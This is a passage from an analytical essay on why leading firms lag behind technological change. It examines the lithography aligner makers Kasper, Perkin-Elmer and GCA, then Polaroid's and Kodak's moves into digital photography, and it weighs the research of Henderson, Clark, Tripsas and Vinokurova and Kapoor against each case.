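This is adaptation lag as the first section defined it. Kasper had learned from past success that processing caused most errors, and it kept that belief despite complaints from its own customers. Henderson and Clark do not say how many complaints there were or how long they continued, so we can't tell when a reasonable first guess turned into lag. But the rival explanations fit the aligner badly. Kasper was already selling machines with a proximity mode, and making that mode work would have taken few sales from its other products, so cannibalization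 gave it little reason to leave the mechanism alone. The task wasn't hopeless either, since Canon succeeded with a machine that had the same components.

It is less clear why Kasper failed as a company than why its proximity aligner failed. Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that it also had trouble designing an accurate automatic alignment system and running a high-volume factory, and that its top management changed several times in the late 1970s. With those problems, Kasper might have failed even if its gap mechanism had been good.

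### Perkin-Elmer's forecast

Perkin-Elmer led the industry with its scanners when its engineers compared them with steppers. According to Henderson and Clark, the engineers correctly forecast how the individual parts of both machines would improve but failed to see that better resists and lenses would combine to give steppers a decisive advantage.

Other people in the industry made similar mistakes. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, describes how, from 1977 on, experts kept predicting that aligners would soon reach the limit of what light could print. They started from a standard formula for the smallest detail an aligner can focus on the wafer:

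resolution = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture.

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and *k*₁ depends on things such as the quality of the lens and the resist. In the late 1970s the experts took *k*₁ to be about 1, the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167, and the shortest usable wavelength to be 0.24 microns. The limit was therefore 0.24 / 0.167, or about 1.44 microns.

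The trouble with a larger aperture was that it reduces the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)².

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With *k*₁ at 1, that requires an aperture of at most 0.5 / 3, or 0.167 again. The mirrors in scanners could not provide an aperture much larger than that either.

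The limit depended on the scanner's design and on what customers could handle at the time, although it looked like a limit set by physics. Steppers used lenses that could be made much larger. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the resolution, which allowed an aperture of 0.5 and lowered the limit to 0.48 microns. Better resists and finer process control then reduced *k*₁ to as little as 0.5 in research settings, which halved the limit again. Meanwhile, IBM had invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography, one of the technologies that experts expected to take over.

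People across the industry, including some with no scanner to sell, made the same kind of error as Perkin-Elmer, so the company's own routines are not needed to explain it. Its engineers may well have taken the scanner's design for granted, as Henderson and Clark's theory predicts. But the future of steppers was also hard to judge in the late 1970s. Aligners with the larger lenses first appeared in 1978, and it was not clear until 1980 that chipmakers would widely accept them. Perkin-Elmer is therefore a weaker case of lag than Kasper, which received complaints about its own machine.

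### GCA and Nikon

GCA took the lead from Perkin-Elmer with its stepper, then lost it to Nikon, which introduced the second generation of steppers. GCA at first dismissed Nikon's machine as a copy, much as Kasper had dismissed Canon's. Unlike Kasper, GCA later fully recognized the threat, but it still could not build a machine that performed as well.

Henderson and Clark blame the way GCA organized its engineers. Each department was responsible for one component, and communication between departments followed the layout of the first stepper. The engineers could refine each component as far as possible. But Nikon had changed how the optical system worked with the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA were responsible for understanding such interactions.

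GCA did not recover even after it corrected its mistaken belief about Nikon's machine, so that belief was probably not its only problem. This suggests that a firm's routines can hold it back even after its managers understand the situation. If so, a sound and funded decision by the board is not enough to end an adaptation lag.

Henderson's 1994 paper contains a simpler explanation, though. Nikon and Canon were large companies with extensive experience in optics, and in the 1980s they made a series of breakthroughs in lens design that took some years to reach their Western rivals. If Nikon won because it had a better lens, GCA needed a better lens too, and reorganizing its departments would not have provided one. Second-generation steppers had both larger lenses and new links between the lens and the mechanical system, so it is hard to say how much of Nikon's advantage came from each.

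### What incumbents got for their money

A small budget can also lead to an inferior machine. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, used data from the same field study to separate how much incumbents invested from how productive their investment was.

An innovation is radical in the economic sense if it is drastic, leaving the old product unable to compete. It is radical in the organizational sense if it makes much of what a firm knows obsolete. When an innovation is both, as it often is, economic and organizational theories both predict that entrants will do better than incumbents, the first because entrants have more to gain and the second because they have less to unlearn. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, aligners offered a way to tell the theories apart because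 all the innovations in Henderson's data were incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical in the organizational sense.

Models of preemption predict that incumbents will invest more than entrants in innovations that are incremental in the economic sense. Henderson found that they did so when the innovation was also incremental for the organization. When it was organizationally radical, the incumbents' research was significantly less productive than the entrants'. In *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2013) quote Henderson's further finding that incumbents invested no more than entrants in these organizationally radical innovations, apparently because they "rationally anticipated" that their research would be less productive.

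Given the last finding, incumbents may have failed to outspend entrants because they expected to get little for their money. A study that looked only at budgets might miss this and attribute their restraint to the replacement effect.

Incentives alone do not easily explain why incumbents were less productive than entrants. A firm with little to gain from a new technology should get more per dollar, because it will fund only its best projects. Suppose three projects cost $10 million each and would bring in $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. An entrant that funds all three gets $3.33 for each dollar, while an incumbent that funds only the first gets $5. Henderson's incumbents spent no more than entrants on organizationally radical innovations, which also rules out the opposite explanation, that they outspent entrants to keep them out and ran out of good projects.

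The product histories are hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents anticipated poor results. Kasper thought its gap mechanism was entirely adequate, and GCA at first thought Nikon had copied its design. A firm that mistakes a new generation for a minor extension will give it a small budget, so its accounts may look just like those of a firm that invests little because it knows its own weakness. Outdated routines would hurt both firms, but only the second would be making a reasoned decision about how much to spend. To tell which kind of firm the incumbents were, one would need to know what their managers expected when they set the budgets.

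### Other reasons for low productivity

Wu and colleagues suggest that an incumbent could rationally spend a lot on an inferior product if it makes use of the firm's existing sales force, factories and distribution network. For example, in 1953 National Cash Register (NCR) bought the Computer Research Corporation, whose 102-A computer used binary arithmetic and suited scientists. NCR wanted to sell computers to businesses through its own large sales force, but a senior engineer recalled that talk of a binary machine scared the salesmen. Under pressure from headquarters, the computer engineers designed a decimal version, the 102-D. Judged only as a computer, the 102-D may have looked like a poor use of research money, but NCR's salesmen were willing to sell it.

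The explanation might account for some of the incumbents' low productivity in aligners, but it does not fit Kasper. Kasper believed that its gap mechanism worked, so it did not knowingly accept a poor one in exchange for easier sales.

Size is another possible reason that incumbents' research looks less productive. In *Big firms have different incentives*, Clancy and Dyevre note that larger firms generally get fewer innovations per dollar of research, and consider different incentives as one explanation. A company that sells a thousand machines a year can profit from a small improvement that would not repay a company selling ten, so the larger company has good reason to fund more projects with modest results. If incumbents are usually larger than entrants, their research will look less productive even when technology is not changing. But among aligner makers, Kasper was small while Canon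 and Nikon were large, so size is unlikely to explain why Kasper did worse than Canon.

An incumbent can look unproductive because its routines are out of date or because its rival is unusually good. Canon and Nikon were large entrants that brought knowledge of optics from their other businesses, so comparing incumbents with them measures that advantage along with any handicap from the incumbents' routines. A comparison with entrants that had no background in optics would be fairer.

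Incentives may also matter inside the firm. Kaplan and Henderson's *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change* (2005) gives the example of an engineer who works nights and weekends because managers have promised to take care of people who "do the right thing." The promise is not in any contract, so the engineer relies on the managers' long record of recognizing and rewarding good work. After a radical change in technology, managers no longer know what good work looks like, and they have no record of rewarding the new kind. If they change the rules, their staff may think they have broken the old promise.

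An engineer at a company like GCA might keep improving one component because that has always earned promotion. The engineer is responding to incentives, and the company has an adaptation lag because its rewards still fit the old product. Kaplan and Henderson conclude that incentives and beliefs develop together, and that separating them, as is usually done, is convenient but misleading. Low productivity is therefore evidence against the claim that the *firm* had too little to gain, but not against every explanation that involves incentives.

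### How far the evidence goes

The interviews began in 1987, six years after Kasper had left the industry. The interviewees knew which machines had succeeded, so hindsight may have made the gap mechanism seem a more obvious problem than it was. Sending the histories back for correction would catch wrong dates and names, but not a bias that all the readers shared. Some errors still got through. Henderson and Clark write that Kulicke and Soffa, which sold the first successful aligner in 1965, held nearly the whole market for the next nine years, but also that Kasper had about half of it in 1973. Cost and sales figures depend less on memory, which is one reason to give Henderson's 1993 result more weight than the stories about any one firm.

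All this evidence comes from a single industry. Henderson and Clark chose it partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation harming established firms, so it can't show how often leading firms survive such innovations. They had developed the idea in other industries, including cars and ceramics, before applying it to aligners. Wu and colleagues cite a similar result for typesetting machines, where a 1997 study by Mary Tripsas found that incumbents invested at least as much as entrants in each new generation and still made technically inferior products.

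There is also a risk of calling an innovation architectural only after incumbents have failed at it. Henderson and Clark's definition reduces this risk because it does not mention failure. But almost any improvement changes some link between parts, so they had to judge which changes were important. They did so from interviews and company records, when they already knew which firms had lost. They did not pick only the transitions that suited them, though, because their sales table covers every generation of optical aligner up to 1986. Their 1989 working paper on the same idea even used the term "generational" innovation.

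In a stricter test, engineers who had not seen the sales figures would rate how much each new machine changed the links between its parts, and researchers would then check whether the ratings predicted which leaders fell. The test would have to include incumbents that survived, which are the subject of *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (2004). *The Other Disruption* (2017) draws on Henderson's research to recommend an integrated organization as the first rule for surviving an architectural change. If that is right, incumbents whose engineers work across components should survive such changes more often than those organized like GCA.

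Some of the causes lie outside the firm. Adner and Kapoor studied nine generations of lithography technology from 1962 to 2005 and found that a firm gains less from being early when the products customers need alongside its machine, such as masks and resists, are not ready. Tuck School of Business' *Upstream, Downstream in an Innovation Ecosystem* reports that serious problems with these products entirely removed the advantage of moving first. An incumbent could then launch a good machine early and sell few, and its routines could be wrongly blamed. Kasper may have had this problem too, since it offered proximity mode several years before chipmakers widely adopted it. But unready masks or resists would not explain why its engineers mistook Canon's redesigned gap mechanism for a copy of their own.

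## Polaroid: strong digital technology and an old business model

GCA understood that Nikon's machine threatened it but could not build one as good. By contrast, Polaroid, which made instant cameras, had a working digital camera by 1993 that was arguably ahead of everyone else's, but did not sell one until 1996.

Tripsas and Gavetti studied Polaroid's move into digital imaging in depth. Earlier research on routines had explained slow adaptation mainly by firms' tendency to learn by searching close to what they already know. Tripsas and Gavetti argued that managers' beliefs also matter, because they direct this search and so help determine which skills a firm builds up. Their article appeared in late 2000, about a year before Polaroid filed for bankruptcy, so they wrote it without knowing that the company would collapse, although its digital business was already losing money.

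### Two beliefs from the instant camera

Edwin Land founded Polaroid in 1937 to make polarizing filters, and the company sold its first instant camera in 1948. *Polaroid into digital* (Buse, 2010) explains that Land called the process "one-step" photography because it replaced the developing, rinsing, fixing and drying that followed an ordinary exposure. With the SX-70 camera of 1972, the photographer only had to press a button and watch the print develop. The SX-70 took eight and a half years and $500 million to create, according to *Polaroid*, a 2009 MIT lecture by Davies that summarizes the case study. Polaroid's sales grew by 23 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s.

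Gavetti later described two beliefs behind this success in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. The first was that technological breakthroughs create their own markets. Davies adds that Polaroid therefore saw little need for conventional market research. The second was that all the money in photography is in film and other supplies. Under its razor-and-blades model, Polaroid sold cameras at or below cost and earned its profit on the film.

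Suppose, with invented figures, that Polaroid loses $5 on each camera and makes $4 on each pack of film. A family that buys one camera and ten packs earns the company $35. The model works only if the family needs film and can't buy it from anyone else. Both conditions held for decades. Polaroid's patents kept other companies out of instant film, and although Kodak entered the market in 1976, Polaroid forced it out by 1985 and later collected more than $900 million in damages.

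To claim adaptation lag, we must be able to name the earlier market that rewarded Polaroid's way of choosing projects, and here that is easy. Neither condition held in digital photography, because a digital picture uses no film and many companies can sell the printer and paper to anyone who wants a print.

### From the laboratory to the shop

Polaroid began digital research early, setting up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Davies reports that digital imaging accounted for more than 40 percent of research and development spending by 1989, and 66 percent by 1996. Polaroid's belief in breakthroughs probably helped, because it gave the company good reason to fund a difficult new technology, even one far from the chemistry it knew.

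In the mid-1980s the digital group tried to make an electronic version of the classic Polaroid camera, which would take a picture and print it on the spot. The project's code name was PIF, for "printing in the field". Neither the sensors nor the printing technology of the time was good enough for a consumer product, so the group gave up the printer and worked on the camera. By 1993 it had a prototype of a consumer camera that recorded about a million pixels.

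Without the printer, Polaroid had nothing to sell customers after they bought the camera. The group did not mind, because its members thought that digital cameras were the future of photography. Senior managers objected. By Gavetti's account in the Tuck School of Business essay, they won the argument, and the group had to turn to a medical product.

That product was Helios, a laser printer for medical images. Diagnostic Imaging's *Polaroid restructure business will cut overhead medical unit* describes its process as dry, meaning that hospitals did not have to develop images in liquid chemicals. Polaroid showed Helios to radiologists in 1989 but only began shipping the large-format version at the end of 1995. Enterprise Garage, a blog that retells the case, reports that Helios received up to four times as much money as the consumer camera. Helios suited Polaroid's managers because it produced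 a print and used up supplies.

Polaroid sold its microelectronics laboratory to MIT in 1993 and did not launch a digital camera until 1996. That camera, the PDC-2000, cost between $3,000 and $5,000, and by Enterprise Garage's count about 40 other companies were already in the market. A year later, more than 90 percent of Polaroid's revenue still came from its established products.

Polaroid's difficulty therefore differed from the one Henderson found among aligner makers, whose research produced less than that of entrants. Nobody has compared how much Polaroid's research produced per dollar with how much its rivals' did, but a megapixel prototype in 1993 is hard to call a poor result. Polaroid lost its advantage in bringing the technology to market.

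Such a delay also limits what a firm can do later, because a company that keeps its camera in the laboratory gets no practice in making it cheaply, selling it through electronics stores or replacing it with a better model the next year. When managers finally approve the camera, it does badly, which seems to confirm their doubts. This resembles a competency trap, except that the engineers have already learned the new technology and the rest of the company lacks practice.

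### What the managers knew, and when

Two documents show how Polaroid's managers imagined the future. The National's *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall* (2021) reproduces a company flow chart from 1985 in which everything leads to one box, labelled "Instant Hard Copy". Buse describes a sheet that Polaroid gave its shareholders in 1991, which showed a Polaroid camera, a Polaroid print, a scanner, a computer and a laser printer, with a prediction that businesses would convert their images into digital data. That prediction was right, but the process still began with scanning a Polaroid print, a step that digital cameras make unnecessary.

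Polaroid's managers expected digital imaging and invested in it, but were still wrong about how anyone would make money from it.

Polaroid's belief in prints was a reasonable guess in 1985. PIF's failure gave little reason to doubt it, since the project failed because the parts were not ready. In 1993 the digital group told senior managers that people would want a camera without film. This forecast deserved some weight because it came from the company's own experts, but managers could fairly discount it because the group was arguing for its own product. By 1996 some 40 companies were investing on the basis of the same forecast. This was stronger evidence that customers would buy such cameras, but it did not prove that anyone would profit from them. Polaroid's belief probably became lag after the mid-1990s. The case for calling it lag in 1993 is much weaker, even though the decision to divert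 the digital group now looks like the critical mistake.

Zimmermann and Milling, in *A Generic Model of Organizational Inertia, Attention, and Change*, offer one account of how managers can overlook such a shift. In their simulation, customers who favour a new strategy put pressure on a firm, but managers feel only that pressure multiplied by the attention they pay to those customers. If half of a firm's customers want digital cameras and managers give them a fifth of their full attention, managers feel the same pressure as if a tenth of customers wanted the cameras and had their full attention. Inertia also builds up in every period the firm does not change. Zimmermann and Milling name Polaroid as a company that misjudged the importance of a new group of customers. Their model shows that inattention could produce a long delay followed by a late change, but it is not evidence that Polaroid's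 managers were inattentive. They may have listened to these customers and concluded that serving them would not be profitable.

### Whether high margins were worth holding out for

Once customers are ready to buy another company's digital camera, Polaroid loses the film sale whether or not it makes a digital camera of its own. Even a camera with a much lower margin than film is therefore worth making if it repays what it costs to develop and launch. For example, if that cost is $100 million and the camera brings in $500 million in sales, Polaroid needs a margin of 20 percent to break even. It had good reason to doubt that its margin would be that high. According to Enterprise Garage, Polaroid's managers feared that digital cameras would bring them into competition with consumer electronics companies such as Sony and Toshiba, which could make cameras in large numbers and had no need to sell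 film.

The price of the PDC-2000 also makes the delay look less harmful. Polaroid charged at least $3,000 for the camera in 1996, so it probably could not have sold a digital camera to many families in 1993. An earlier launch might have won professional customers and given the company three more years of practice, but it would not have won the mass market.

Film, however, remained profitable for a long time. Buse quotes Polaroid's chairman as saying in 2005, four years after the bankruptcy, that the instant film business was still profitable but did not have much life left. A manager who refused in 1993 to give up film profits for camera profits was not obviously wrong.

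Polaroid's treatment of Helios is the best reason to suspect that managers followed a fixed rule in these decisions. They turned down the camera because its profits were doubtful. They should have been as strict with Helios, a medical printer that took more than six years to reach its large-format version, but they gave it more money. Diagnostic Imaging reported in early 1996 that the digital imaging division, which included the medical and graphic arts businesses, had lost $190 million the year before, and Polaroid eventually sold the Helios technology. Helios may have been a sensible gamble at first, since hospitals buy supplies steadily and Polaroid knew how to profit from supplies. But if managers demanded less proof for Helios because it used film, they were applying the old business model when they should have been testing whether it still worked.

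### A new chief executive

Gary DiCamillo replaced MacAllister Booth as chief executive in 1995. That December Polaroid announced it would cut 1,300 jobs and take a $195 million charge to save $90 million a year. Diagnostic Imaging's *Polaroid reorganizes business groups* (1996) reports that the company regrouped its operations into consumer, commercial and new businesses, with medical imaging among the new ones. Soon afterwards DiCamillo said Polaroid wanted partners to help make and sell Helios, and would put no more research money into medical imaging or graphic arts until it had analysed both businesses.

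The new management therefore reconsidered an expensive project within months. It also seems to have partly given up the belief that inventions create their own demand. *Polaroid Corporation*, a company history on Encyclopedia.com, reports that in 1996 Polaroid gave cameras to a group of people and asked them to record what they used the cameras for.

Polaroid's belief in the instant print lasted longer. When the company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2001, it said that it still had high expectations for Opal and Onyx, two technologies for printing digital pictures instantly. In the same statement, carried in F2-eZine's *Content Archive #9* (2002), Polaroid said that it was looking for buyers for all or part of the company. A company seeking buyers will praise whatever it has to sell, so the statement is only weak evidence of what Polaroid's managers believed.

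A product much like PIF eventually reached the market. Former Polaroid employees developed a paper with dye crystals embedded in it, and Polaroid, by then under new owners, used it in a pocket printer called the PoGo. Buse wrote that high cost and poor image quality had kept its sales very low. Those sales count against the old belief but are not a fair test of it, because by 2009 many people were used to looking at pictures on a screen, and a good instant printer might have done better in 1996.

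We can't tell from the change of leadership whether the razor-and-blades model ruined Polaroid. If DiCamillo had abandoned the model on his first day, the company would still have faced about 40 competitors in a market where it had little commercial experience. Failure then would have shown only that 1996 was too late. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether Polaroid had good reasons to delay. If it did, it should have moved faster as film sales weakened, because it had less to lose from a camera without film. Polaroid did launch such a camera in 1996, but by then it also had a new chief executive, so either weaker film sales or the new leadership could explain the launch.

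### Other threats to instant film

Polaroid's core business was in trouble before digital cameras could have done it much harm. *Polaroid Corporation* reports that sales and camera use had dwindled by 1995, and attributes this to cheap 35-millimetre cameras and faster developing. Mirzayev (2024), in *Implications of Risk Management in the Case Study of Polaroid Company*, adds video cameras and the spread of one-hour photo labs from the 1980s on. These labs made instant prints much less valuable because customers could get better pictures an hour later.

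According to Mirzayev, Polaroid's revenue peaked at about $3 billion in 1991. Kodak paid Polaroid damages that same year, so the peak may include this one-time payment. If so, the instant business was weaker than it looks from the total.

Polaroid's decline began with one-hour labs, so managers' beliefs about digital cameras cannot explain it, but they could still explain why the company found nothing to replace instant film. Even success in digital cameras might not have lasted, since by 2005 Sony Ericsson was advertising a mobile phone on British television as a good way to take pictures. No other company depended so heavily on instant film, so there is no close comparison for judging whether Polaroid had a good option.

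### Identity as a filter

In the 2009 study *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"*, Tripsas followed a second company through its entire life. This time the subject was organizational identity, which is what insiders and outsiders see as central to an organization. An identity comes with norms about what the organization may properly do. Tripsas calls a technology identity-challenging if it departs from what people expect of a company with that identity.

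The company had trouble profiting from such technologies for two reasons. First, its staff noticed and interpreted events in ways that fit its identity, so they could miss an opportunity altogether. Henderson and Clark's information filters have a similar effect, but here people screen out news because it seems to concern a different kind of company. Second, the identity had become part of the firm's routines and outsiders' beliefs, so deliberate efforts to change it were difficult and disruptive.

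The title suggests that this company benefited from the change that ruined Polaroid. If so, starting out with the new technology does not protect a firm, since defining its business as "digital photography" can narrow its view just as "instant photography" can.

If senior managers' beliefs are the only obstacle to change, new managers should quickly choose different projects. If the obstacle is identity, meaning the kind of company that customers, staff and investors all expect, new managers will be drawn back to the old kind of project. Polaroid's continued interest in instant printing under DiCamillo fits the identity explanation somewhat better. The company's later owners were less constrained. They put the Polaroid name on plasma televisions and portable DVD players that other companies made, and in 2008 they announced the end of instant film.

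### How much one company can prove

The Polaroid case disproves the claim that leading firms fall behind only because they ignore a new technology or can't master it. It also shows in some detail how a belief about profits can stop a working invention from reaching customers. But a single case can't show how often this happens, or that Polaroid would have survived if its managers had believed something else.

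The conclusions people draw from the case have also become stronger over time. In 2000 Tripsas and Gavetti wrote that the Polaroid story illustrated the importance of managers' beliefs in directing search and adaptation. In his essay after the bankruptcy, Gavetti wrote that Polaroid failed *because* its managers refused to adapt their beliefs. The bankruptcy made the outcome worse but added little evidence about why Polaroid failed, so the earlier, more modest claim is safer.

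The comparison between the camera and Helios is stronger evidence than the company's overall fate, because both projects had the same senior managers in the same years. But they had different customers, prices and competitors. A better test would ask people who did not know the results to estimate the likely profit of every project Polaroid considered between 1981 and 2001, using the original documents. If projects that used film or paper received more money than those estimates justified, the razor-and-blades belief would be the likely reason.

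Comparing companies can also help. Earlier research had shown that incumbents struggle with changes in technology but had seldom examined why some invent in the new field better than others, so Cohen and Tripsas (2018) followed several photography firms from analog to digital. Two companies facing the same change can suggest different explanations. Like Polaroid, Kodak earned high margins on film and went bankrupt, yet Vinokurova and Kapoor found only limited evidence of inertia in half a century of its decisions.

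## Kodak and Fujifilm: what the company records show

In the popular story, Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975, shelved it to protect film, and went bankrupt in 2012 because it had ignored digital photography. In a milder version from the business school GLOBIS, Kodak saw the change coming but kept planning around its existing business, while its Japanese rival Fujifilm considered what else it knew how to do.

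Vinokurova and Kapoor compared this story with Kodak's own records. For a draft dated 2022, they interviewed 27 people who had taken part in Kodak's decisions and worked there for an average of 24 years. They also read annual reports, official filings, executives' speeches, the employee newspaper and financial analysts' reports. From these sources they identified 24 major decisions between 1972 and 2007: ten product launches, five changes of leadership, and nine acquisitions, sales or reorganizations. The published version, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025), reaches much the same conclusion but explains one episode differently.

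The list of Kodak's decisions probably makes the company look more active than it was. It comes mainly from letters to shareholders, which describe what a company has done. A decision to shelve an invention would not appear there, though inertia often consists of such omissions. The list also leaves out new products based on existing technology, such as the disposable film cameras of 1987.

### What Kodak knew and what it spent

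Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, finished the prototype of the first portable digital camera in 1975. Kodak patented it but did not sell it. Managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television screen, and thought the pictures were too coarse and the camera was too expensive.

Kodak probably lost little by not trying to make a cheap electronic camera in 1975, since Sony could not make one even in 1987. When Sony demonstrated an electronic camera in 1981, it expected to charge about $660. The camera reached the United States six years later and cost $4,000.

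According to the 2022 draft, Kodak was forecasting as early as 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, and digital cameras did begin outselling film cameras in 2002. The draft also reports that Kodak spent a third of its research budget on digital technology from the early 1980s. Neither claim appears in the 2025 article. Former employees supplied some of the forecasting models, and people are more likely to keep forecasts that came true, so it is hard to know how many managers in 1978 believed that digital would replace film.

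Kodak's products are better evidence that it took digital photography seriously. In 1986 it built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1991 it launched a digital camera for professionals, the DCS, which cost $20,000 to $25,000 and had sold 974 units by 1994. It then designed and made one of the first digital cameras for consumers, which Apple sold from 1994 for $749.

George Fisher, who had come from Motorola to become Kodak's chief executive in 1993, expected the digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year. "We thought that digital would come fast," Fisher said later. In its mid-1990s plans, Kodak assumed that customers would switch to digital sooner than they did, which is the opposite of the mistake described in the popular story.

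Kodak also responded to Sony quickly, while film was still very profitable. In 1982, a year after Sony's demonstration, it showed a device that displayed film pictures on a television and let the user crop them and correct the colours.

### Why the spending did not pay

Vinokurova and Kapoor give three reasons for Kodak's failure. First, managers judged new businesses against the profits of film, which few others could match. Second, it was unclear how the new technology would develop, who would buy it and how anyone would make money from it. Third, Kodak faced what Adner and Kapoor call an "illusion of resilience", in which an old technology seems to thrive because problems elsewhere are delaying the new one.

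Several problems slowed the adoption of digital cameras. Some early models needed ten AA batteries to take 70 pictures. Customers also needed a computer with enough memory to store the pictures, and in 1996 a home printer could take ten minutes to print one in colour. Kodak could do little about most of these problems. Meanwhile, film sales kept growing, so every year the company could compare a healthy film business with a digital one that lost money.

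There was a good case for waiting in these conditions, and Kodak's research gave the company the kind of information that makes waiting worthwhile. Kodak also tried to profit from the delay with hybrid products that combined film and digital technology. The Photo CD of 1992 gave customers their ordinary photographs on a disc as well as on film, but few consumers wanted it. A disc held 100 pictures and cost $20, and the player that showed them on a television cost $350 to $500.

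Vinokurova and Kapoor count the hybrids as attempts at renewal. The hybrids could also be a sign of lag, since nearly all of them required customers to keep buying film. But they were reasonable products to offer until digital cameras improved. When the Photo CD came out, a $900 digital camera recorded only 0.3 million pixels, while a disc held pictures of about 18 million pixels.

Fujifilm made a similar bet. In 1996 it joined Kodak, Canon, Minolta and Nikon in launching the Advanced Photo System (APS), a new film format with some digital features. The companies expected to sell eight million APS cameras in 1997 but sold fewer than half that many. Kodak and Fujifilm both backed APS, so that decision does little to explain why only Kodak went bankrupt.

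### The copier business

According to the draft, one episode does look like inertia. In 1975 Kodak launched the Ektaprint, an office copier so good that a future chief executive of Xerox compared its effect on his company to an atomic bomb. Kodak had more than half of the high-volume copier market by 1978, but less than 20 percent by 1984.

In the draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor partly blame Kodak's hesitation over an unfamiliar business model. Kodak was used to selling its products through dealers, whereas copier companies rented machines directly to customers and charged for each copy. To compete, Kodak needed a national sales and service organization, which its managers were reluctant to build. Vinokurova and Kapoor call this the closest match to existing accounts of inertia, but add that a 1970s decision is hard to connect to a bankruptcy in 2012.

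The 2025 article attributes Kodak's difficulties in copiers to Xerox's response. Xerox released a direct competitor to Kodak's Ektaprint in 1979, then overhauled its design and manufacturing. It earned about as much from copiers as Kodak did from all its businesses, so it could spread the cost of research over many more machines.

This explains why Kodak lost ground in the 1980s, but not why it started so small. In 1975 Kodak had 300 to 500 copier salespeople and 1,400 technicians, while Xerox had 13,500 salespeople and 24,000 technicians. For the next few years Xerox had no machine as good as Kodak's. Kodak may have had good reasons to grow slowly. It wanted only customers who made at least 40,000 copies a month, and to be sure of serving them well. To tell whether the old business model held Kodak back, we would need to know whether the copier managers asked for a larger sales force and,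 if so, why senior managers refused.

### Standards inherited from film

Vinokurova and Kapoor treat high profit targets as part of the situation that Kodak's managers faced, but a target can also be an outdated belief. Film was so profitable because very few companies could make it. A manager who expects the same profit from a product that many companies can make is relying on a lesson from a different market.

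As an invented example, suppose film earns 25 cents a year on each dollar invested, investors would accept 10, and digital cameras are likely to earn 14. If film is a mature business that can't absorb more money, its 25-cent return shouldn't affect where Kodak invests its next dollar. Kodak should invest in cameras because 14 is more than 10, and a manager who insists on 25 will wrongly refuse. If cameras are likely to earn only 6 cents, Kodak shouldn't invest under either standard.

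Kodak's digital business did not break even until 2003, so it would have missed even a modest profit target. Film's profits may have made managers impatient with digital cameras, but the losses alone would have made any manager impatient.

The target may have done more harm by influencing which other businesses Kodak bought. Its managers thought that, at worst, digital photography would have margins as thin as those of consumer electronics, so they looked for a more profitable business. In 1988 Kodak paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, 62 percent more than the market price of its shares. Colby Chandler, then chief executive, called health care "the highest-margin business of the future".

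A high-margin business does not give its buyer a high return if the purchase price already reflects the margin. Critics complained that Kodak paid 23 times Sterling's annual earnings when it could have bought the battery maker Duracell for 10 times earnings. At those prices, $100 bought $4.35 of yearly profit from Sterling or $10 from Duracell, so Sterling's profit would have had to more than double to earn Kodak as much per dollar spent.

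Kodak had a serious argument for buying Sterling. Kodak owned a library of 500,000 chemical compounds from its film research, and Sterling knew how to test and sell drugs. By 1991 the health business provided about a quarter of Kodak's earnings. But Kodak had borrowed to buy Sterling, and by 1993 it owed $9.5 billion. Fisher later said that film was the only business producing significant cash and that it could not fund all the others. Kodak sold Sterling in pieces in 1994 for about $6.2 billion, a gain of roughly 3 percent a year on the purchase price, before counting what Kodak put into the business or earned from it.

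The promise of high profits drew Kodak into home inkjet printers, its last large venture, as it had drawn the company into copiers and drugs. In 2000, analysts at Lehman Brothers pointed out that ink cartridges were among the few products with margins like those of film. Kodak appointed Antonio Perez, who had worked at the printer maker Hewlett-Packard, as chief executive in 2005 and launched its printers in 2007. It charged about $50 more than its competitors for a printer and half as much for ink, hoping to win the customers who printed most. The venture was still using up cash when Kodak filed for bankruptcy.

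A firm that keeps looking for another business like film after several failures may well have an adaptation lag. However, Kodak's ventures failed for different reasons, so one failure was not clear evidence against the next attempt. Kodak also had more than 145,000 employees in the 1980s, and a company of that size could not sustain itself on a small business with thin margins. At least two senior managers, Fisher and the finance chief, Harry Kavetas, considered a very different future for the company. In the mid-1990s they held merger talks with companies including Xerox, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, hoping one would buy Kodak.

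Vinokurova and Kapoor found that Kodak hoped to match film's profits until the late 1990s, but speeches, shareholder letters and interviews are not enough to show whether managers re-examined that target. A historian would need the papers managers used to approve projects. These should show the minimum return each digital proposal had to promise, and whether managers changed it after Sony's demonstration in 1981, Fisher's arrival in 1993 or the loss of 1997. They should also show whether film projects such as APS had to meet the same minimum, and whether anyone worked out what a much smaller Kodak would cost to run. If managers recalculated the minimum as film's prospects changed, the target was reasoned, rather than a routine copied from one year's plan to the next.

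Film also set Kodak's standard for picture quality. In 1982 Walter Fallon, the chief executive before Chandler, told a trade convention that one frame of 35-millimetre film could record as much as an electronic camera with about 18.5 million pixels. Few customers needed that much. According to a 1981 speech in Kodak's archives, 80 percent of film cameras in use cost less than $50, and a digital camera could match their pictures with a little over 2 million pixels. Kodak still designed the Photo CD to hold pictures with 16 times the resolution of the televisions customers would view them on.

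Kodak's belief that digital cameras had to match film quality is more likely to be an example of adaptation lag than its profit target, because Kodak already had evidence that most people were content with lower quality. It is less clear that the belief did much damage, because until the mid-1990s a digital camera that could match film cost thousands of dollars, and a lower standard would not have given Kodak a cheap camera to sell.

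### What the analysts rewarded

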